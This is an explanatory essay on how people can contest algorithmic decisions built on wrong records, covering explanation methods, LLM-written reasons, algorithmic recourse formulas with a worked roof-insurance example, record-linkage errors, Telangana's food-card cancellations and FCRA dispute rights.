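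A highlight can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In an experiment in *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), people judged some wrong classifications to be closer to correct when they saw the image region behind them. One involved a picture labeled "lemon" instead of "pot pie", with the pulp of a lemon highlighted. The effect appeared only for certain ambiguous images, which the paper suggests could plausibly have more than one label. Many disputed roof photographs are also ambiguous, and a highlight around a shadow may make it easier for an owner or underwriter to believe the shadow is a hole.

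Different attribution methods can also give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into this. One had seen a method count a bankruptcy toward a loan denial and another count it against the denial. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on a dataset that described each criminal defendant by seven facts, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. When the researchers showed people conflicting explanations and asked them to choose, 86 percent of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favorite method, or gave no way to decide.

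The explanation methods tended to disagree more as the number of facts and the complexity of the model grew, which is an argument for simple scorecards in decisions that people may want to contest. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. That would make explanations more consistent, but it wouldn't prove them right, and all the methods would still start from the same file.

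Bordt and colleagues were more pessimistic about disputes, where the company giving the explanation and the person receiving it want different things. An engineer looking for a bug wants the most informative explanation, but a lender facing a complaint has a reason to prefer one that is hard to challenge. The lender can get one without lying, by choosing among legitimate methods and settings. When the researchers applied four explanation methods to the same model and the same person's record, SHAP gave great weight to the first of 12 facts, while DiCE ranked the ninth highest.

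The lender can also influence the reasons given through its choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but SHAP could give different reasons for a case on which they agreed. On breast cancer data, the SHAP results for a model with 96 percent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same type of model trained on random labels, so a plausible set of reasons is weak evidence that a model learned anything useful. Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner with enough access to verify an explanation would usually do better to test the decisions directly.

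### What people do with explanations

Even an accurate explanation has to help the reader notice a problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices, but only some saw the model's formula.

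The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula did worse at correcting this price than those who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout. In the last experiment, some participants also saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the gap essentially disappeared. A company could do something similar by flagging doubtful entries in a person's file, such as a photograph that predates a roofing permit.

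Later studies give more reasons for caution. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that, contrary to its assumption, participants did not read all the explanations in detail. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews experiments with deliberately wrong explanations. In one, people identifying birds became less accurate, especially if they weren't experts. In another, on architectural styles, people also did worse at the task afterwards, when they worked without the AI.

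People also infer more from an explanation than it supports. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports interviews in which participants saw several explanations of the score of a fictional applicant named Alex. Their tasks included working out what Alex could change to reach a score of 50 and predicting a second applicant's score from Alex's explanations alone. The study found that more information may not correct a misreading unless someone points out that the earlier inference was unfounded. A homeowner might similarly take "roof condition" to mean that someone had inspected her roof.

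The type of explanation matters too. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants were more accurate in both tasks when shown similar examples than when shown the weight of each feature. In a roof dispute, the examples might be photographs of other roofs with the same grade. If they all had missing shingles and hers did not, she would have a specific objection.

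The closest comparison of explanations with underlying records comes from fact-checking. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. For each claim, they could open the two documents the system had relied on before deciding whether to accept the verdict or do more research. Some also received a written explanation of the verdict, or of how certain the system was. Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8 percent of decisions and the explanations in 51.8 percent.

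The explanations seem to have made people check less. Among participants without a written explanation, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that had one. This did not clearly lead to worse decisions, since all the groups accepted the wrong verdicts about a third of the time. One participant said that reading the explanations had helped them spot errors in the AI's logic.

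Almost everyone in that study opened at least one document. In earlier studies that provided only links to sources, between 10 and 28 percent of people followed them. Warren and colleagues think more people looked partly because the documents were on the same screen. If so, Georgia's new law is flawed because it lets insurers send instructions for getting the image instead of the image itself. A person about to lose her insurance has more reason to look than a paid volunteer, but the notice may also confuse or frighten her.

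Researchers do not seem to have run the experiment most relevant to these disputes. They would have to give people files about themselves with a few planted errors, show some of them an explanation and others the source record, and count how many found the errors and appealed.

Court cases offer weaker evidence. Stewart collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, people who had obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those with none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and does not claim that access caused the wins. His coding probably also widens the gap, because in borderline cases he counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such plaintiffs are likely to have stronger cases anyway.

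### Reasons written by language models

A company can now have a language model write the explanation. Given a roof grade and a decision not to renew, the model can produce a fluent letter about the risk of leaks. The letter may be a reasonable description of worn roofs in general. But the model may not have taken part in the decision, and if it received only the grade, it could not have detected that the photograph showed another house.

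Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such text helps people recognize wrong answers. They recruited high school graduates and gave them difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but generally not enough to solve the problem, much like a homeowner reading about roof risk. There were 25 people in each of five groups. The share of wrong answers that each group accepted follows from the published precision and recall figures:

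| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Arguments for an answer made people more likely to accept right answers, but no better at rejecting wrong ones. The group that saw arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, and accepted more right ones than the group that saw only the answer. Each group judged wrong answers only about a hundred times, so differences of this size in how many they accepted could be due to chance. Stronger models are now available than those in the study. They would not necessarily change the result, because the researchers set the share of wrong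 answers themselves, and they might write more convincing arguments for wrong answers.

An insurer could apply the idea by having a model list reasons why the decision might be wrong, such as an image that is 14 months old or a dark patch with straight edges. The model would need the image and its date, or it could list only generic reasons. The insurer would have little incentive to make the list good, so a regulator or consumer group might be better placed to write the model's instructions.

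The letter may also give a reason that played no part in the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* notes that a creditor could give an innocuous reason for a denial that depended on a protected characteristic. This could happen without anyone intending it if a language model filled a gap in the file with a common reason.

*Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) points out that people making high-stakes decisions must often document their reasons as they decide, which guards against inaccurate accounts afterwards. An insurer could similarly log the grade, the image and the guideline it applied when it makes a decision, and let a language model rephrase only what is in that log. A reviewer could then compare the letter with the log. If the grade was wrong, the letter would repeat the error, and the owner would still need the photograph to find it.

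## Can algorithmic recourse help when the record may be wrong?

An insurer can give a homeowner reasons and also say what to do, for example "clean your roof and we will renew your policy". Researchers have worked for nearly a decade on computing such advice from models. Most of their methods treat the facts on file as correct, so they can mislead someone whose file is wrong.

For example, an imaginary insurer starts each roof at 100 points, subtracts 2 for each year of its age and 30 if it is stained, and renews the policy if the score is at least 50. Dana's roof is 12 years old and clean, but software has classified a shadow on it as a stain. Her score is therefore 100 − 24 − 30 = 46, and the insurer drops her. With correct data, she would score 76.

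In the earlier notation, *x* (the truth) is a clean 12-year-old roof and *x′* (the file) is a stained one. The model gives *m*(*x*) = 76 and *m*(*x′*) = 46, and the threshold is *t* = 50, so correcting the file would save Dana's policy.

### The smallest change to the file

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the result to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for automated decisions because they don't require disclosing how the model works. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have approved his loan if he had earned £45,000.

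To find such a statement, a computer searches for the set of facts *c* that minimizes

λ(*m*(*c*) − *y*)² + *d*(*x′*, *c*)

Here *y* is the score the person needs, and the first part is the squared gap between *y* and the score for *c*. The second part, *d*, measures how far *c* is from her file. The computer raises the weight λ until the score for *c* is close enough to *y*. The result is roughly the file most similar to hers that would have produced the score she needs.

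Wachter and colleagues suggest this measure of distance:

*d*(*x′*, *c*) = Σₖ |*x′*ₖ − *c*ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

For each fact *k*, the computer takes the difference between the file and *c*, divides it by MADₖ, and adds up the results. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person is from the median. If a typical roof's age is 6 years from the median, a change of 2 years counts as 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. With this measure, *c* tends to differ from the file in only a few facts, which keeps the explanation short.

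Either of two changes would save Dana's policy. Changing the roof age to 10 would bring her score to exactly 50, and removing the stain would bring it to 76. The formula picks the roof age because the squared gap penalizes 76 for overshooting the target.

The insurer could instead treat every score of at least 50 as equally good and choose by distance alone. But if most roofs are clean, the median absolute deviation for stains is zero, and the distance formula divides by zero. Someone at the insurer would then have to decide how many years of roof age a stain is worth.

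So Dana might receive the message "If your roof had been 10 years old, we would have renewed your policy." She finds the roofer's invoice, sees that the roof is 12 years old, and concludes that the insurer made no mistake.

Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would guide people to errors in their data, since a person who doesn't know which facts mattered may have to check tens of thousands of items. Like any explanation, a counterfactual can do this only if it names the incorrect fact. Wachter and colleagues also recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, and a second one would have told Dana about the stain. The most useful list for finding errors would contain every fact that could have changed the result on its own, including facts that nobody can change.

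Such facts can also reveal other grounds for a challenge. In one test by Wachter and colleagues, a model predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The counterfactual for two Black students was that their predicted grades would have been average if they had scored higher on the exam and been white. This is useless as advice, but it is a good reason to object to the model. The researchers caution that counterfactuals don't supply the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for racial bias.

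### The cheapest action

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, looked for actions that a person could really take. They define recourse as the ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. Their method finds the action *a* that solves this problem:

minimize cost(*a*; *x′*) subject to *m*(*x′* + *a*) ≥ *t* and *a* ∈ *A*(*x′*)

The action *a* lists a change to each fact on file, and the cost measures how hard those changes are. *A*(*x′*) is the set of changes open to someone with that file. It excludes changes to fixed facts, such as a person's age in years, and allows some facts to change in only one direction, since a person can gain a PhD but not lose one. If the problem has a solution, it is the easiest permitted way to get a better result. If it has none, that proves no permitted action will help. The method applies to linear models,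 which add up weighted facts, like the one Dana's insurer uses.

For loans, Ustun and colleagues propose using percentiles to measure how difficult a change is, so that moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as harder than moving from the 50th to the 55th. For roofs, difficulty can be measured in dollars. If a cleaning costs $600 and would raise the score on file to 76, while a new roof costs $15,000 and would raise it to 100, the method recommends the cleaning.

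But Dana's roof is already clean. She needs a dated photograph showing that the dark patch was a shadow, which she could take herself for free. The method cannot find this remedy because it searches only for changes to the roof, not to the file.

The insurer could add "send a photograph" to the permitted actions. This would be the easiest action for every owner with a clean roof, but no honest owner of a stained roof could take it. The insurer can't tell which group Dana was in without *x*, and it has only *x′*. It would therefore have to offer the option to everyone and check what they sent, which amounts to running an appeal.

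A fuller notice could still reveal the error to Dana, even though that isn't its purpose. Ustun and colleagues suggest that lenders send rejected applicants a "flipset", a list of alternative changes that shows the current and required value of each fact. In a hypothetical example, one item is to reduce credit cards from five to three, and another is to cut debts from $3,250 to $1,000. Dana's list would include the line "Roof stained: yes → no", where she would see the incorrect "yes".

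Ustun and colleagues also warn that advice can do harm if it changes the prediction but not the actual outcome, as when it gets someone a loan that she still can't repay. One of their flipsets, for a typical 28-year-old, oddly included increasing the number of payments that were 60 to 89 days late from zero to one.

### Actions with side effects

Dana's more expensive option, a new roof, would change two facts at once, because a new roof is also an unstained one. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that advice should take account of such links. Their version of the problem is

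minimize cost(*a*; *x′*) subject to *m*(*c*) ≥ *t*, where *c* = *F*ₐ(*F*⁻¹(*x′*))

*F* is a set of equations describing how the facts about a person depend on one another and on her hidden circumstances. *F*⁻¹ calculates those circumstances from the file. *F*ₐ is the same set of equations after she takes action *a*, so *c* is the set of facts that would result. The action must also be feasible and the result plausible.

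In their example, a lender approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times his bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If the two facts were independent, he would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people save 30 percent of their salary, so that balance = 0.3 × salary + *u*, where *u* stands for his own circumstances. The calculation has three steps:

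1. Work out *u* from the file: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to a new value, such as $85,000.
3. Work out the new balance: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough.

Now suppose his balance was really $30,000 but a clerk typed $25,000. He already qualifies, since 75,000 + 5 × 30,000 = $225,000. But the calculation uses the typed figure, which gives 2,500 for *u* instead of 7,500, and the resulting advice is still to earn $10,000 more a year. Correcting the balance with a bank statement would get him the loan without a raise.

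When the file is right, these methods do improve the advice. Karimi and colleagues compared them on a German credit dataset for 50 people whom a model had rejected. Advice that ignored the causal links between facts required on average 39 percent more effort with one type of model and 65 percent more with another. Under the older method, one 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years, but under the causal method he could apply after one year for $800 less.

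The equations are hard to know in practice. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) treats them as unknown and takes a probabilistic approach. Wachter and colleagues had left causes out, partly because a company would struggle to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public. They also argued that it makes sense to treat facts as independent when looking for errors. They are right, because a clerk who mistypes someone's balance does not change that person's salary. A company would therefore need one kind of calculation to help people improve their circumstances and another to help them check their files.

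Karimi and colleagues separate facts that a person can act on, such as a bank balance, from facts she can change only indirectly, such as a credit score. Like a credit score, the entry "roof stained" is something Dana cannot edit herself. It will change only when the insurer buys a new image or accepts other evidence. The calculation could return "take another picture" as the easiest action if the insurer first accepted that its own records might be wrong, and then included in its equations the steps from roof to image to label, with shade as one cause of the label.

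### A repair that the insurer cannot see

Dana's neighbor Ruth also has a 12-year-old roof, but hers really is stained. The two files are identical, so both owners score 46 and receive the same advice. Suppose both pay $600 for a cleaning:

| | Dana (clean roof, misread) | Ruth (stained roof) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on file | 46 | 46 |
| True score before the cleaning | 76 | 46 |
| True score after the cleaning | 76 | 76 |
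| Score on file until the next image | 46 | 46 |
| Score if the insurer accepts a dated photograph | 76 | 76 |

Ruth followed the right advice, but she would still lose her policy if the insurer looked only at its old image. In the formulas, an action changes the file directly, from *x′* to *x′* + *a*. A real repair changes the roof's actual condition, *x*, and the file changes only when someone updates it. The next image could arrive after the policy has ended. Georgia and Indiana address this by requiring insurers to offer a renewal once the owner proves the repair.

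The next image could also be wrong. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that earlier methods assume nothing about the person changes except what she does. In practice, recourse leads to a new decision about the same person, possibly under different conditions. If a tree shades both roofs and the software reports a stain because of the shade in three images out of ten, cleaning raises Ruth's chance of passing on the next image from 0 to 70 percent, while Dana's chance is 70 percent whether or not she pays for a cleaning.

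Plečko and colleagues offer methods for estimating the effects of recourse from records of the same people before and after they acted. Insurers that buy images of the same houses every year could build such records. The insurers could then tell owners how often roofs pass after cleaning, and would probably notice houses where stains appear in some images but not others because of the lighting.

### Advice that stops working

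Companies also update their models. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, measured how much advice survives an update. They computed advice from one model, trained a second model on changed data, and checked whether people who had followed the advice would pass under the second model. They also tested a method of their own, which looks for advice that would still work after the worst change to the model within a set range. These are their results for logistic regression, a simple type of model, with cost measured as the total change to a person's facts:

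| Data and reason for the update | Wachter and colleagues' method | Ustun and colleagues' method | Upadhyay and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit data, after corrections of coding errors | 54% | 53% | 94% |
| California small-business loans, after a change over time | 31% | 16% | 98% |
| Portuguese students, after a change of school | 29% | 43% | 67% |

The German data is the closest to Dana's situation, because the model changed only after someone had corrected mistakes in the records. Nearly half of the advice from the two older methods then failed, although the figures varied widely between test runs. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) had already found that data corrections could invalidate advice, including advice from causal methods. An insurer that fixed hundreds of misread roofs and retrained its model would be right to do so, but it could break promises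 to owners who were halfway through their repairs.

More durable advice tends to require more change. On the German data, the robust method's advice required about three times as much change as the method of Wachter and colleagues. The causal method of Karimi and colleagues held up in 93 percent of cases there, but required more than four times as much change. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* proves a trade-off between how much change the advice requires and the chance that an update will invalidate it.

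If Dana's insurer might raise its threshold to 80 next year, a score of 76 might no longer be enough, so the safe advice would be to get the $15,000 roof. That advice protects someone like Ruth from paying for a repair that soon stops being enough, but if Dana follows it, the mistake about her roof would cost her 25 times as much.

Wachter and colleagues suggest a simpler protection, in which the company promises by contract to give the person the result she wants if she meets the stated terms within a set period. The company would then bear the risk of its own updates.

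The advice itself can also lead to a model update. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) studies what happens when many rejected applicants follow such advice. Their actions change the patterns in the data, and a company that refits its model may reject them when they reapply. The paper finds that advice can fail in this way if the recommended actions affect, or depend on, facts that do not cause the outcome. It recommends advising people to change only the causes of the outcome.

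Roof stains are a likely example. Suppose stained roofs leak more often only because they tend to be worn, and thousands of owners have their roofs cleaned. The insurer would then cover many worn roofs with no stains, and the next version of the model, trained on their claims, would learn to ignore a clean surface. Cleaning her roof might then no longer help Ruth much. Advice to replace cracked shingles would be safer, because that makes a leak less likely.

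*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) treats advice, people's responses and retraining as a loop, and offers algorithms with formal guarantees that the loop stabilizes. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (2026) considers applicants who compete for limited places. If an insurer kept only the 1,000 best-scoring houses in a county, every owner who improved her roof would make it harder for the others to qualify. Some owners could follow the advice exactly and still miss the cutoff, even if the scoring formula had not changed.

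Dana has a stronger claim than owners who are trying to improve their roofs, because she qualified under the old model and threshold. The insurer should therefore judge her challenge by those, which it can do only if it has kept them. Wachter and colleagues recommend that companies either compute counterfactuals when they make a decision or archive a copy of the model.

### People whom no action can help

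Sometimes no advice can help a rejected person. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, checked every combination of facts that a rejected person could reach under rules that apply to everyone. For example, nobody can add two years to an account's history without also growing two years older. The figures below show the share of rejected people whom no permitted action could help. XGBoost and random forests are models that combine many decision trees.

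| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the home-equity data, the XGBoost and random forest models predicted about equally well, so a lender could choose the one that left fewer people without recourse and keep about the same accuracy. A single feature can also leave people without recourse. Ustun and colleagues traced a lack of recourse in a credit card model to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted, and suggested replacing it with one that recorded only recent defaults.

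Other people have recourse in theory, but only through drastic changes. Ustun and colleagues trained one model on data that included people under 35 and another on data that left them out. The median rejected young adult had to move some fact by at least 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second.

Common software can conceal these problems by suggesting impossible actions. Kothari and colleagues found that DiCE, a popular program for generating counterfactuals, did so for 42.1 percent of the people whom the XGBoost model rejected on the home-equity data. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) points out that even advice that is possible for people in general may be impossible for a particular person. For example, an owner who doesn't have $600 cannot follow the advice given to Ruth.

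Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose a different way to choose the reasons in a notice. For each fact *j*, they calculate the probability that a random permitted change to that fact alone would get the person approved:

μⱼ(*x′*) = Pr(*m*(*x′* + *a*) ≥ *t* | *a* ∈ *A*ⱼ(*x′*))

*A*ⱼ(*x′*) is the set of permitted changes to fact *j*, along with any changes that necessarily follow. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor applies for credit. She could reduce her loans to two, one or none, and the model would approve her in two of those three cases, so the score for loans is 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always work, so its score is 1. She can't choose her age, so its score is 0.

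They compared these scores with SHAP, the attribution method described earlier, for a person whom a model had refused credit. SHAP listed four facts, none of which could have helped if changed alone. The responsiveness scores picked out monthly income and multiple credit lines, the only two facts that could have.

This is clearly better for someone who accepts her file, but it can hide a mistake in the file. Suppose a lender's file says that an applicant once defaulted on a loan, but the default belongs to a stranger with the same name. Nobody can undo a past default, so it gets a score of 0 and drops off the notice. If the default also leaves her no way to qualify, she may receive no explanation at all if the lender follows Cheon and colleagues, who suggest withholding explanations from people whose predictions cannot change and alerting developers or regulators instead. Their concern is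 reasonable, since reasons she can't act on could lead her to make pointless changes, but if she had been told about the default, she could have shown that it wasn't hers.

Dana has the opposite problem. The stain gets a responsiveness score of 1, the highest possible, because removing it from her file would always bring her score above 50. But the stain is actually a shadow, so she can't remove it by cleaning.

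Cheon and colleagues note that notices are supposed to serve separate goals, including correcting errors and helping people get a better result later. A lender could serve both goals by giving the applicant one list of the facts that counted most against her, so she can check them, and another of the changes that would help.

### Who chooses the advice?

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, question whether a company can give good advice even when its file is right. They identify four assumptions behind such advice:

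- A change to a fact corresponds to a clear action. But a man told to raise his income might take a new job, which would reset his length of employment and could get him refused again.
- The company can compare different facts by looking only at the data it trained the model on. Dana's insurer cannot, since the data does not show how many years of roof age a stain is worth.
- The advice affects nothing else in the person's life. An owner who cuts down a tree to satisfy her insurer may then pay more to cool the house.
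- The model is stable over time, always responds to a fact in the same direction, and has only two possible outcomes. The tests by Upadhyay and colleagues show how badly advice can fare when a model changes.

Research has since addressed some of these points, particularly links between facts and changes to the model. The objection about power is harder to answer. Barocas and colleagues warn that a company that reveals only part of its model may choose that part in its own interest. An insurer that wanted fewer customers could truthfully tell Ruth that a new roof would save her policy and leave out the cleaning. To choose advice that suited her, the insurer would need to collect more data, about her budget and plans, when she may already object to how much it has.

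Telling Dana every option would limit her insurer's discretion, but Barocas and colleagues note that it could eventually reveal the whole model. For her insurer's model, three results are enough. Her file scores 46, a roof two years newer would score 50, and an unstained one would score 76, so each year of age takes off 2 points and a stain takes off 30. Revealing the model would be a real loss to a company that has built a complicated one, but a much smaller loss when the scorecard is this simple.

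Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano define recourse, as quoted by Karimi and colleagues, as "the systematic process of reversing unfavorable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies". They argue that it supports trust and what they call temporally extended agency, the ability to make plans and carry them out over time. A homeowner with a 30-year mortgage has to be able to count on insurance, and a refusal disrupts her plans much less if she can do something about it.

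This argument supports a broader kind of recourse than the formulas provide. If recourse means reversing bad decisions, it includes sending the insurer a photograph that persuades it to renew Dana's policy. The narrower technical definition, changing one's circumstances to satisfy a fixed model, leaves out people whose circumstances were recorded incorrectly.

### Matching the remedy to the fact

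The advice fits when the fact on file is true and the person can change it. In the other cases, she needs something else:

| | She can change the fact | She cannot change the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The file is right | Advice works: Ruth cleans her roof and proves it | Advice has nothing to offer, and she can only dispute the rule or the prediction |
| The file is wrong | Advice misdirects: Dana pays to clean a clean roof | Advice may hide the error: the applicant never hears about the stranger's default |

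Even in Ruth's case, the advice may help her but not the insurer. If the stain was harmless algae, the $600 she spent got her a policy but did not make the roof any less likely to leak.

The insurer cannot tell from the file whether it is writing to Dana or to Ruth, but it can make the advice conditional. The notice could include the dated image with the dark patch marked, and say: "If this is a stain, clean it and send us the receipt. If it is not, send us a dated photograph." Ruth would call a cleaner, and Dana would take a photograph.

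## How can a person dispute scraped, bought or linked records?

Dana could answer her insurer with a photograph because the dispute was about something she could see. A loan applicant whose file lists a stranger's default has a harder task. The default happened, and the record of it may be accurate in every detail, but a company wrongly linked that record to her without asking either person.

### How a record ends up with the wrong person

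Databases rarely share a reliable identity number. US courts generally keep Social Security numbers out of public records, so a company that wants to add court judgments to its files has to compare names, addresses and dates of birth. Its software narrows the search, perhaps to records with the same surname in the same state, and then scores how similar each pair of records is.

Many of the scoring methods descend from one that two Canadian government statisticians, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, published in 1969. For each field, such as surname, the method compares *p*, the chance that two records agree if they belong to the same person, with *q*, the chance that they agree if they belong to different people. Agreement multiplies the odds of a true match by *p* ÷ *q*, so a shared rare surname counts for more than a shared common one. The company links the pairs that score above an upper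 threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and has a clerk review the rest.

In an invented example, Maria Garcia applies for a loan, and the lender's supplier searches a database of 1 million court judgments for her name and city. One person in 10,000 has her full name and one in 50 lives in her city, so on average 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 50 = 2 judgments against strangers will match both. One adult in ten has a judgment in the database. If Garcia has one, there is a 76 percent chance that it matches her name and city, since clerks misspell names and people move. The expected number of her own matching judgments is therefore 0.1 × 0.76 = 0.076.

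| Details that agree | Strangers' judgments expected to match | Her own judgments expected to match | Chance that a match is hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and city | 2 | 0.076 | 4% |
| Name, city and year of birth | 0.029 | 0.074 | 72% |
| Name, city and full date of birth | 0.00008 | 0.074 | 99.9% |

Although only one person in 500,000 shares her name and city, 96 percent of such matches would be wrong because the database is so large. The real figures could be worse, because the calculation treats name and city as unrelated. People with the same surname often live near one another, and a father and son can share a name and an address. If the software also gives every surname the same weight, people whose names are common where they live will be linked to strangers' records more often than anyone else.

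In 2017 the three nationwide US credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, began requiring a name, an address and either a Social Security number or a date of birth before listing a civil judgment. Nearly all judgments failed to meet this requirement and disappeared from credit reports. Companies that screen tenants and job applicants still report court records.

TransUnion sold an alert that compared only first and last names with the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because the alert had flagged him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could claim damages. The misleading alerts about the others had stayed in TransUnion's own files. So a person who finds a wrong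 link before it harms her can ask for a correction, but she may be unable to claim damages in federal court.

### A car owner in Hyderabad

The government of Telangana, a state in southern India, used record matching to help decide which households could keep buying subsidized food. Its Samagra Vedika system links records from many government databases, including vehicle registrations, into profiles of residents. Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi reported in Al Jazeera in January 2024 that the system had tagged Bismillah Bee's husband, a rickshaw puller, as a car owner. The family lost its subsidized food, and officials believed the system over her when she told them there was no car.

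The reporters found that between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. The cancellations had several causes, and nobody has published the share that came from Samagra Vedika. In April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cancelled cards in the field. The state received 491,899 recheck applications. By July 2022, officials had processed 205,734 of them and found 15,471 of those households, or 7.5 percent, eligible.

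That percentage is not the system's error rate, because it leaves out more than 286,000 applications that were still waiting and every household that had moved, given up or never heard of the recheck. The officials may also have consulted some of the same databases that produced the cancellations. But households that thought they had been wronged were probably more likely to apply, which would push the figure up. The recheck does show that at least 15,471 eligible households had lost their cards, and that the state could have found this out by visiting them first.

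Bee had to prove that her family did not own something, which is much harder than proving that it did. The state could have compared the address on the vehicle registration with hers. Before a US federal agency cuts a person's benefits because of a computer match, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 generally requires it to verify the information independently, tell the person what it found and give them time to contest it.

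### Four steps under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

For private companies' files, the main US law is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). It regulates consumer reporting agencies, and it gives the person a sequence of rights:

1. **Notice.** A lender or insurer that takes adverse action because of a consumer report must tell the person, name the agency that supplied the report, and explain that she can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute it.
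2. **Access.** The agency must show her the information in her file on request, along with its sources.
3. **Dispute.** She tells the agency which item is wrong. This is free, and the agency must pass the dispute to whoever supplied the item within five business days.
4. **Reinvestigation.** The agency usually has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if she sends more information during that time. It must correct or delete an item that turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify, and send her the result.

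If the agency sides with the supplier, she can add a short statement to her file or sue. *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, filed in the Eightfold case, cites statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation, plus punitive damages.

Job applicants get notice earlier than loan applicants, who learn of the stranger's default only after they are refused. Before ordering a consumer report, an employer must tell the applicant in a standalone document that it intends to order one, and get her permission. If it then plans to reject her because of the report, it must first give her a copy and a summary of her rights, so she should have a chance to point out the stranger's default while the job is still open.

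The rule on items that an agency cannot verify puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, much as Maine's hearings do, but its protection depends heavily on what the agency checks. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers the act, reported that the three nationwide bureaus settled about 15 percent of disputes themselves and sent the rest to the companies that supplied the data. A supplier that looks up Maria Garcia's disputed judgment will find that a court did enter a judgment against a Maria Garcia, and it will confirm the error unless someone asks whether she is the same person.

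Disputes can still work. In a study published in early 2013, the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people review their credit reports with a helper. About a quarter disputed something that could have mattered, and about four in five of those obtained a change. Fifty-two people (5 percent of the total) ended up in a better credit tier. The study is old, and people without a helper would probably have found fewer errors and given up sooner, but it shows how many errors people can find when they see their files and know what to look for.

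Some errors affect a person's credit score without appearing in her file. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a coding error that allegedly altered some of the credit scores one agency sent out between March 17 and April 8, 2022. Someone who checked every entry in her file during those three weeks would not have found the error. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does not help much, because it lets an agency leave scores and other predictors out of the file it shows her, although a lender that used a credit score in refusing her has to disclose it.

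### Who falls outside the act

The act applies when a company assembles or evaluates information about consumers to supply others with reports that help them decide on credit, insurance, a job or something similar. A lender that refuses someone because of its own record of her past payments is not using a consumer report, so she has no agency to send a dispute to. A law like this one would not have covered Telangana's matching of its own databases either.

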